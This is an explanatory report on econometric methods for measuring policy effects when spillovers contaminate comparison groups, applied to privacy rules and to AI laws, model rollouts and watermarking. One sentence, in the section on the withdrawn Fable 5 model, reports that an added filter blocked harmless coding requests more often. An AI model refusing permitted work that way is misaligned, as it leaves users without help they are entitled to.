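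Dropping the exposed places from the comparison can make the estimate less accurate if the remaining places differ from the treated one. In *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, Cao and Dowd (2019) simulated a policy with a true effect of 5 that also reached the 13 places most like the treated one, then built a synthetic control from the 37 unexposed places. When those 37 places closely resembled the treated one, the typical error was 1.1 and a placebo test detected the effect 99% of the time. When they differed a lot, the typical error was 3.8 and the test detected the effect only 20% of the time.

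Researchers also have to know which units to drop from the comparison. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini, 2026) simulates a policy that 200 US counties adopt and that spills over to every county bordering them. A researcher who assumes that spillovers reach only counties with centres within 30 km misses 89% of the exposed untreated counties and underestimates the total effect of 5.45 by 0.41. A 60 km limit misses 22% and reduces the error to 0.11, but it also labels many unaffected counties as exposed, which makes the spillover estimate worse. A wider limit is therefore better for researchers who mainly want the effect on the treated counties.

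### Grading units by exposure

Most large firms do some business in Europe, so dropping every exposed firm may leave none to compare. Researchers can instead compare firms that do more business there with firms that do less. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, did this for firms around the world before and after 2018, and found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% while their sales did not fall. Frey and Presidente's *The GDPR effect*, which describes an earlier version of the study, measures exposure as the share of output that each industry in each country sells to the EU. In that version, they estimated that profits fell by an average of 8% for firms targeting EU markets.

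Suppose profits fall by 1% in an industry that sells 10% of its output to the EU, and by 5% in one that sells 50%. Each extra 10 points of exposure costs 1% of profits. Now suppose the law also made every firm in the world spend another 2% of its profits on compliance. The falls become 3% and 7%, but the difference is still 4 points. The method would miss the extra cost because it recovers only the part of the effect that grows with exposure.

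Measuring a firm's exposure by its share of sales in Europe also assumes that the effect grows linearly with that share. But a firm with 5% of its sales in Europe may have to redesign its whole product, in which case it bears nearly the same cost as one with 50%. Using an industry average assigns the same exposure to a firm that never exports and a firm in the same industry that sells mostly to Germany.

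### Modelling spillover by distance

Butts keeps the exposed units and estimates the spillover on them. The regression has a separate term for comparison units in each ring around the treated area, such as 0 to 50 miles away and 50 to 100 miles away:

change in outcome = common trend + τ × treated + δ₁ × first ring + δ₂ × second ring + … + error

The model estimates the common trend from units beyond the last ring, so τ is the total effect and each δ is the average spillover at its ring's distance. Estimating the direct effect requires extra terms for treated units near other treated units.

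Butts applied this to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal programme that built dams and supplied cheap electricity from the 1930s. The ordinary estimate is that it cut farm employment by 5.1% per decade between 1940 and 2000. But farm employment also fell by 3.7% per decade in counties within 50 miles, probably because workers left for factory jobs inside the area. With rings out to 200 miles, the estimated cut grows to 7.4%. The same correction shrinks the estimated gain in factory jobs from 5.6% to 3.5% per decade, which is no longer statistically significant, because nearby counties seem to have lost factory jobs to the valley.

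Physical distance matters little to a website, so the rings can use other measures. Butts suggests supply chains or network links, and for a privacy law the rings could group firms by their share of EU customers. The method still needs a group that the law doesn't affect. A last ring that is too close leaves some spillover in the estimate, while one too far out leaves few units to show the common trend.

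### Synthetic control that allows for spillover

Spillovers can do more damage to a synthetic control than to an ordinary comparison. The bias is:

bias = −(sum of each comparison unit's weight × the spillover on it)

If one state's law also raises the outcome by 20 units in one of 40 comparison states, an equally weighted comparison gives an estimate of the law's effect that is 0.5 units too low. A synthetic control that gives that comparison state a weight of 0.4 gives an estimate that is 8 units too low. Synthetic control puts the most weight on places that behave like the treated one, and those may also be the places that the treated place's law influences most.

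Cao and Dowd's correction starts by building a synthetic control for every unit, treated or not, from data before the law. The researcher then lists the untreated units that may be exposed to spillovers. Assuming the pre-law relationships between units still hold, the researcher estimates the law's effect on the treated unit and its spillover on each listed unit by finding the set of effects that best fits the later data. Omitting an exposed unit biases the result, so Cao and Dowd advise listing any unit that might be exposed.

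They tested it on California's cigarette tax of 25 cents a pack, which took effect in 1989 and is a classic case for synthetic control. Nevada had a large weight in the standard analysis, but Californians could buy cigarettes there. The corrected estimates suggest that the tax raised Nevada's sales by about 27 packs per person in the second year. The standard method includes those packs in its estimate of what Californians would have smoked without the tax, and so exaggerates the early fall in California. After the correction, the effect in the first two years is not significantly different from zero.

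### Comparing one firm's versions

A researcher can also compare what the same firm does in different markets, as in the studies of paired privacy policies and of websites loaded from several countries. The gap between a firm's versions is the law's effect in the covered market minus the spillover in the other. The American website in the earlier example had 12 trackers for Europeans and 17 for Americans, and would have had 19 for everyone without the GDPR. The gap of −5 is the effect on Europeans (−7) minus the spillover on Americans (−2).

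Sales have the same problem. Quan (2023), in *Tracing Out International Data Flow*, found that the EU share of sales at data-intensive US firms fell by 8% after the GDPR. For a firm that earned $20 million in the EU and $80 million elsewhere, that takes the EU share from 20% to 18.4%. The share alone can't show whether EU sales dropped by about $2 million, sales elsewhere grew by about $9 million while EU sales stayed the same, or the firm moved its effort from one market to the other.

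### When no clean comparison remains

Some laws may affect every possible comparison unit, or affect some of them in ways nobody can observe. Celli and colleagues show that comparing units then can't recover the law's total effect. If researchers know how exposed each unit is, they can still compare treated and untreated units with equal exposure. This gives the switching effect, which is the effect of being covered when others are covered too.

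The alternative to difference-in-differences is to predict each unit's outcome from its own past and treat the gap between the prediction and the actual outcome as the effect. This works even if the law reached everyone. It also gives the average effect over the whole population, including people the law doesn't cover. If a law covers a fifth of all users and removes 10 trackers for each of them and 4 for each of the others, that average is 0.2 × −10 + 0.8 × −4 = −5.2. Difference-in-differences would subtract the change among uncovered users from the change among covered users, giving −10 − (−4) = −6.

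Celli and colleagues reanalysed a study of police guards and car theft in Buenos Aires. After a bombing in July 1994, the government posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions. Thieves might have moved to the next street or avoided the whole neighbourhood, so nobody can be sure which blocks the police left unaffected. In August, protected blocks had 0.050 more thefts a month than blocks one street away, but 0.035 fewer than blocks more than two streets away. Neither difference is statistically significant. Forecasts from each block's own past, which don't require choosing comparison blocks, gave falls of 0.049 in August and 0.046 in September.

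Forecasts are much less precise, though. In the county simulations, forecast estimates varied about five times as much as ordinary ones when the researcher knew which counties were exposed. Forecasts also assume that nothing else changed, which stopped being true for web tracking when browsers began blocking many tracking cookies in autumn 2018. They are therefore most credible in the first weeks after a law starts, but CNIL notes that the GDPR's enforcement has been gradual, so its full effect may take years to appear.

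Bounds need fewer assumptions than a forecast. If firms elsewhere only copied the rule and no activity moved, the estimate is a minimum. An estimate of −6 means that the law removed at least 6 trackers. Evidence on how many firms copied it narrows the range further:

t = estimate ÷ (1 − p)

If between 20% and 50% of the comparison firms followed the law, the true effect is between −7.5 and −12. The calculation becomes unreliable as that share approaches 100%. At 90%, it multiplies both the estimate and its standard error by ten.

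Some applied studies only reason about how spillovers might bias their estimates. De Nicolò and colleagues describe a Norwegian study of how a municipal financial crisis affected sick leave. The study argued that fear and imitation would have raised absence among the comparison workers too, so its estimate was probably too low. This reasoning works only if the direction of the spillover is known. If a privacy law leads American websites to drop trackers but also sends European advertisers to them, the two effects bias the estimate in opposite directions, so it could be too large or too small. Butts adds that with staggered adoption, even a spillover with a known direction can bias the old regression either way, because some of its weights may be negative.

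Researchers can also ask how large a missed spillover would have to be to overturn a result. For the cigarette tax, Cao and Dowd calculate that if the law affected one state they assumed it hadn't, each pack per person of missed spillover would shift the estimate for California by at most about 0.22 packs. Eleven years after the tax, the estimated fall was 19 packs per person. The spillover in one missed state would have to be about 87 packs per person to account for all of that fall, more than three times the largest spillover they found in Nevada. With two missed states, about 49 packs in each would be enough.

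## What these methods can show about AI laws

Most AI laws are new, and few researchers have estimated their effects. One of the first large attempts covers US state laws on AI in election campaigns.

### State laws on AI in election campaigns

From 2019 to 2025, 26 US states passed laws on AI-generated content in elections. Texas and Minnesota prohibit deceptive AI content during set periods, and the other 24 require labels, mostly on deceptive content. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) tested whether candidates used less AI when their state had such a law.

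Researchers searched for the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 candidates for Congress, state office and mayor, and found usable content for about 7,200. Detection software flagged 7.6% of text samples and 6.1% of images as AI-generated. The researchers combined the results into a score for each candidate, from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (all AI content). They found only one website that disclosed AI use, and no disclosures among 505 flagged images. That doesn't show that candidates broke the law, because most of the laws cover only deceptive content.

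The main analysis is a two-way fixed effects regression by state and election year. It tests whether a state's candidates used less AI once its law applied, compared with candidates elsewhere over the same period.

| Candidates | Number | Estimated change in AI score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,175 | −0.018 | −0.059 to +0.023 |
| Federal | 817 | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
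| State | 6,205 | −0.026 | −0.076 to +0.024 |
| Municipal | 144 | +0.010 | −0.061 to +0.081 |

Gueorguieva and colleagues conclude that the laws had no overall association with AI use and that federal candidates under a law used it "modestly less". They warn that neither result is evidence of causation.

Both descriptions understate the numbers. The average candidate for the US House scored 0.062 in 2024, so a fall of 0.035 would remove more than half of the detected AI content. The average candidate for a state's lower house scored 0.057 that year. Relative to that average, the interval for all candidates runs from nearly eliminating AI content to increasing it by about 40%. The estimate is very imprecise and doesn't show that the laws had no effect.

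The federal result also depends on very few elections. In this kind of regression, a state helps estimate a law's effect only if some of its candidates ran with the law and others without it. Nearly all the federal candidates ran on the same day, 5 November 2024. The only others the paper lists are 6 candidates in three special elections in 2023 and 12 in six special elections in 2025. Unless the sample includes races the paper doesn't list, the −0.035 estimate relies on at most nine special elections and partly compares special elections with general ones.

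One of the researchers' own checks supports the same conclusion. They used two methods to code which candidates a law covered, and the methods disagreed on only 0.2% of rows, or about 14 candidates. Switching from one to the other moved the federal estimate from −0.035 to −0.063. The reported confidence interval is probably also too narrow, because clustered standard errors are unreliable when few places change status.

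In the full sample, 14 states changed status, which is better. But states elect different offices in different years. Mississippi's candidates for governor, for example, ran in 2023, before the state's law, and its candidates for Congress ran in 2024, after it. The regression also makes "forbidden comparisons" between states that adopt a law and states that already had one.

The outcome is also a poor match for the laws, because a candidate who polishes a biography with a chatbot raises the score, and most of the laws don't cover that. If one in 20 pieces of AI content were deceptive and the laws eliminated all the deceptive ones, the average score would fall from about 0.060 to 0.057, far too little for this study to detect. The data also leave out video, where deepfakes of opponents may be most common. The researchers couldn't date the text on most websites, which matters because many of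 the laws apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election.

Detection errors add to the problem. The researchers tested their image detector on 340 images, half of them AI-generated according to an earlier study's labels. Their figures imply it missed about a third of the AI images and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. At that rate it would flag more than 6.1% of campaign images even if no campaign used AI. It probably makes fewer false alarms on campaign images, but many of the flagged images may still be real.

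A second model in the paper, which also draws on differences between states, gives the opposite sign. Candidates in states with a disclosure law scored about 6% higher than those in states with no law, and candidates in the two states with a prohibition, Texas and Minnesota, scored about 15% higher. That could happen if legislatures act where campaigns already use more AI. Neither Texas nor Minnesota changed its law during the period, so the figure for prohibitions can't come from a before-and-after comparison.

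### An AI tool that reached Australia later

Companies also create natural experiments when they release an AI feature in some countries first. Change.org, a petition website, added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. It launched fully in the United States, Britain and Canada on 2 October 2023 and in Australia eleven weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses this gap for a preregistered difference-in-differences analysis.

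The study compared the eleven weeks with the 65 weeks before anyone had the tool. It left out the 26 weeks in between, when the company was testing the tool on an unknown share of users. Access to the tool made the typical petition 54 words (49%) longer and raised its reading level by about one and a half school grades. It also raised the average similarity between two petitions posted in the same country and week by 23%.

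Petitions did no better, though. The share that got a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4 to +1.3. This null result is more useful than the one on campaign laws because it rules out a gain of much more than one point, which is small given that about 35% of petitions ever got a comment.

Corpus and colleagues measured access to the tool instead of its use, so these are intention-to-treat effects. They estimate that the tool wrote more than half of the petitions in the countries that had it. If it did not affect the other petitions, its effect on those it wrote was less than twice the intention-to-treat effect.

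The main comparison depends on a single country. Australia held a referendum on 14 October 2023, and the war in Gaza began a week earlier, so interest in petitions may have changed differently in the four countries. Neither event would make petitions 49% longer within weeks, but either could change the share of petitions that received comments by two or three percentage points. A synthetic control that added New Zealand and India gave similar results.

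The study estimates the effect of a product, not a law. It would be closer to a study of a law if a company had held the tool back from a country because of that country's rules. Even then, the company's reasons would matter, because a firm may delay a launch where it expects few customers, and outcomes in such a market might have followed a different trend anyway. A planned launch has one advantage over a sudden loss such as Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, because nobody has to give up a tool they already depend on.

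### The calendar of AI laws

Many researchers will want to study the laws that regulate AI companies directly. These take effect in stages:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | EU AI Act: bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act: duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53: published safety frameworks and incident reports |
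| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act: transparency duties, including machine-readable marks on the output of newly launched systems |
| 2 December 2026 | EU AI Act: marks on the output of older systems, and two new bans |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act, and the first duties under Illinois's SB 315 |
| 2 December 2027 | EU AI Act: duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring (originally 2 August 2026) |
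| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's SB 315: published safety frameworks and independent audits |
| 2 August 2028 | EU AI Act: duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

A researcher who used a single start date for Illinois or the EU would misdate most of the duties. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the text published by the state's General Assembly does not require large developers to write and publish a safety framework until 2028.

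According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment delaying the EU's duties for high-risk uses took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to start. Some firms had probably already built their compliance systems, so their behaviour before the new start date in December 2027 is not a clean baseline. Others may have stopped preparing when the European Commission proposed the package on 19 November 2025. Comparing the two groups would be informative if researchers could tell them apart.

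The change also left the transparency duties in place for new systems. From 2 December 2026, providers must mark the output of systems launched before August, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

Published work already contains errors about when AI laws took effect. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) lists the high-risk requirements among those that began to apply on 2 August 2026. A study that relied on that date would include in its treatment period 16 months when those requirements did not apply.

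### Why rules on the most advanced models are hard to study

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 regulate developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Their heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only a few companies qualify, and they sell in every state, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. Although the states adopted the laws at different times, the same companies are in all three treated groups, and no large US developer remains untreated. Most of these companies also sell in the EU.

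Comparing large developers with smaller ones doesn't solve the problem. If the laws covered five of eight developers, a placebo test could give a p-value as low as about 0.018 (1 in 56). But that figure would mean little, because the laws cover the largest companies by design.

The outcomes that matter most are rare or secret. Legislators want to prevent catastrophes, and a study can't estimate a change in the rate of events that haven't happened. Developers will report serious safety incidents to Illinois officials, but according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the act exempts some of this information from the state's public records law. There will be no reports for earlier years to serve as a baseline.

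Models also change faster than laws take effect. In June 2026 Anthropic was comparing its newest model with Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. Gueorguieva and colleagues used Opus 5.5 to edit their paper later that year. SB 315's audits will start about 18 months after the governor signed the bill. If a developer's models cause fewer problems in 2028 than in 2026, the cause could be the audits, better training methods, or a different mix of users.

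### Designs that remain possible

Researchers can learn more about rules on the uses of AI than about rules on its developers, because a rule on use may cover thousands of employers, campaigns or clinics in one state but not similar ones elsewhere. They can study rules on developers with a few narrower designs.

If a developer offers a feature in the United States but not in the EU, or uses different settings there, researchers can compare the two versions, as they did with privacy policies. This comparison does not detect changes the developer makes in every market.

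The EU's two dates for marking AI output let researchers compare older and newer models from the same company. Models launched from 2 August 2026 had to mark their output immediately, while older ones had until 2 December. A researcher could measure, for example, how often people publish each group's text unedited, then subtract the change for newer models between November and December from the change for older ones. This is a "forbidden comparison" because the control group was already marking its output, but that is harmless if the effect of marking doesn't change over time. The comparison would be weaker if companies started marking older models' output early.

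SB 315 applies its audit rule based on a developer's revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a company that first passes $500 million in 2028 comes under the rule in 2029. A regression discontinuity isn't feasible because there may be only two or three developers near the threshold. Even the 87 teenagers near the cutoff in the Australian social media study were too few. An event study of companies as they cross the threshold is more realistic, but a company that grows past $500 million also gains users, staff and press scrutiny, and the effects of these changes would be hard to separate from those of the audit rule.

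A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Researchers can code these texts as they code privacy policies. Each developer usually has one framework for all its markets, so researchers can't compare jurisdictions, but they can compare topics the law requires with topics it doesn't mention. Suppose a law requires frameworks to cover 8 topics, and the average framework covered 4 of them before the law and 7 after it. Over the same period, its coverage of 8 safety topics the law doesn't mention rose from 3 to 4. The estimated effect of the law is (7 − 4) − (4 − 3) = 2 topics.

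That estimate assumes that both kinds of topic would have grown equally without the law, which is doubtful if legislators chose topics that companies were already starting to cover. It would also be too large if lawyers moved their effort from voluntary topics to required ones. Frameworks also show only what companies promise. From 2028, large developers must also publish a high-level summary of each Illinois audit within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Those summaries could show whether companies keep their promises, although auditors paid by the companies will write them.

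### Two models withdrawn for everyone

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Americans could legally keep using both models, so on paper the order created a treated group and a comparison group.

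In practice there was no comparison group. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, as *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also reports. In terms of the cost model, separate versions were impossible at any price that weekend. Comparing Americans with foreigners would give an estimated effect of zero, even if the effect of losing access was severe, because both groups lost it.

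The models returned less uniformly. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June, and the company was still working to restore it for others, including foreign partners, on 30 June. The approved organisations could be compared with those still waiting, but the government chose them, presumably for their importance to national security, and there were probably few of them. Mythos 5 had also been available for only three days before the order, which is far too short a baseline.

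Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July on Anthropic's own services and was to return to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible. If the gap lasted several days, researchers could compare business customers by the platform they used. However, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often, so the comparison would combine the effects of regaining access and of the change in the product.

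Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, but people who used only those may be a poor comparison group. The customers who switched to Fable 5 in its first three days were probably unusually keen users. Many would also have gone back to the older models when it was withdrawn, which could affect the comparison group by making those models busier.

### Do AI rules spread abroad?

Text watermarking is the clearest case of a company applying an AI rule worldwide. A text watermark is a pattern in a model's word choices that software can detect. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make AI-generated content detectable. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Anthropic marks the output of models launched in the EU since 2 August "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide". Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* presents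 this as part of the company's commitments under an EU code of practice.

It is less clear why the company watermarks text worldwide. Raschka notes in *Claude text watermarking* that the company could add the watermark only for European users, because it needs no separately trained model. Raschka also reports a reader's reply that a provider can't know where a text will end up when the model writes it, and the Act can apply to output used in the EU. On that reading, a user's location is not enough to determine whether the rule applies, and separate versions would be legally risky even if they were easy to build. The company would then be watermarking worldwide to comply with the law rather than voluntarily going beyond it. Either way, researchers can't use Claude users outside the EU to show what would have happened without the rule.

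The EU may not be the only cause. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* notes that AI transparency rules took effect in California the same week. One company's announcement is also weak evidence about other developers.

Rules can also spread through contracts. Okoro and Radeljić studied how the Act might reach firms in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. Some would fall under it directly, such as a Lagos company whose credit scores a European lender uses. Others might face similar demands from European customers, who need their suppliers to provide evidence about testing and data quality. These channels are plausible, but the study is a legal analysis of hypothetical business cases and doesn't measure how many African firms have signed such contracts or changed their systems.

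Copying is easier to document, at least among US states. Illinois modelled SB 315 largely on the California and New York laws (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). A separate Illinois bill would let developers meet some of its requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's safety code.

Outside the United States there is less sign of convergence. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) compares eight jurisdictions as of August 2026. South Korea and the EU have comprehensive AI statutes. Britain relies on its existing regulators, Singapore on voluntary frameworks, and Japan on a 2025 law without penalties for private companies. The United States has no comprehensive federal statute. Other governments may still copy the EU, but its decision to delay its high-risk rules gives them a reason to wait.

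### What cross-country AI indices measure

With so few developers to study, researchers may turn to country-level data and ask whether places with stricter AI laws have less AI investment, hiring or use. Many of the available measures are ratios, and Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, show why these make poor outcomes. Their main example is an index of AI hiring from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries:

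index = growth in AI-related hiring − growth in all hiring

Suppose AI-related hiring grows by 10% in one country while all hiring grows by 2%. In another country, AI-related hiring stays flat while all hiring falls by 8%. Subtracting overall growth from AI-related growth gives both countries a score of 8, although only the first is hiring more AI specialists. If the second country had just passed an AI law, a recession there could make the law seem to have helped AI hiring. More years of data or more country constants would not fix this, because the publisher does not release the two growth rates separately.

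The same problem affects measures of AI models. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models, the share of comparisons that included one of Anthropic's Claude models fell from 34.6% to 16.4% between June and August 2024. The share fell mainly because 14 new models joined the site and took 57% of the later comparisons. With the mix of Claude models held fixed, Claude's win rate against the same opponents was unchanged, so the drop in share did not reflect worse performance against them.

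Bertamini and colleagues also tested how much a cross-country study of the hiring index could detect. In European data, a typical increase in the index goes with employment growth about 0.5 percentage points slower. But most of the signal comes from two or three countries, so a panel of 24 countries has about as much information as 2.3 equally informative ones. A study of that panel would have an 80% chance of detecting the true effect only if it were about 2.1 points, or 4.5 times the estimate. In the data that run to 2025, the association disappears when they leave out 2021, a year with a break in the employment survey.

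Measuring laws across countries is also hard. Bertamini and colleagues scored each country's AI policy from 0 to 3, with one point for having the EU AI Act in force. Every EU member gains that point on the same date, so a comparison among members can't show what the Act did. Prabhakar and colleagues' framework is much more detailed, but it scores what policies provide on paper, not their enforcement or results. New York City's hiring law might score well on such a scale, although researchers found few published audits.

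If publishers of ratio indices released the underlying counts, researchers could tell whether AI-related hiring had risen or other hiring had fallen. They would still have to separate the effect of an AI law from other influences on both AI hiring and the wider economy, such as changes in interest rates.
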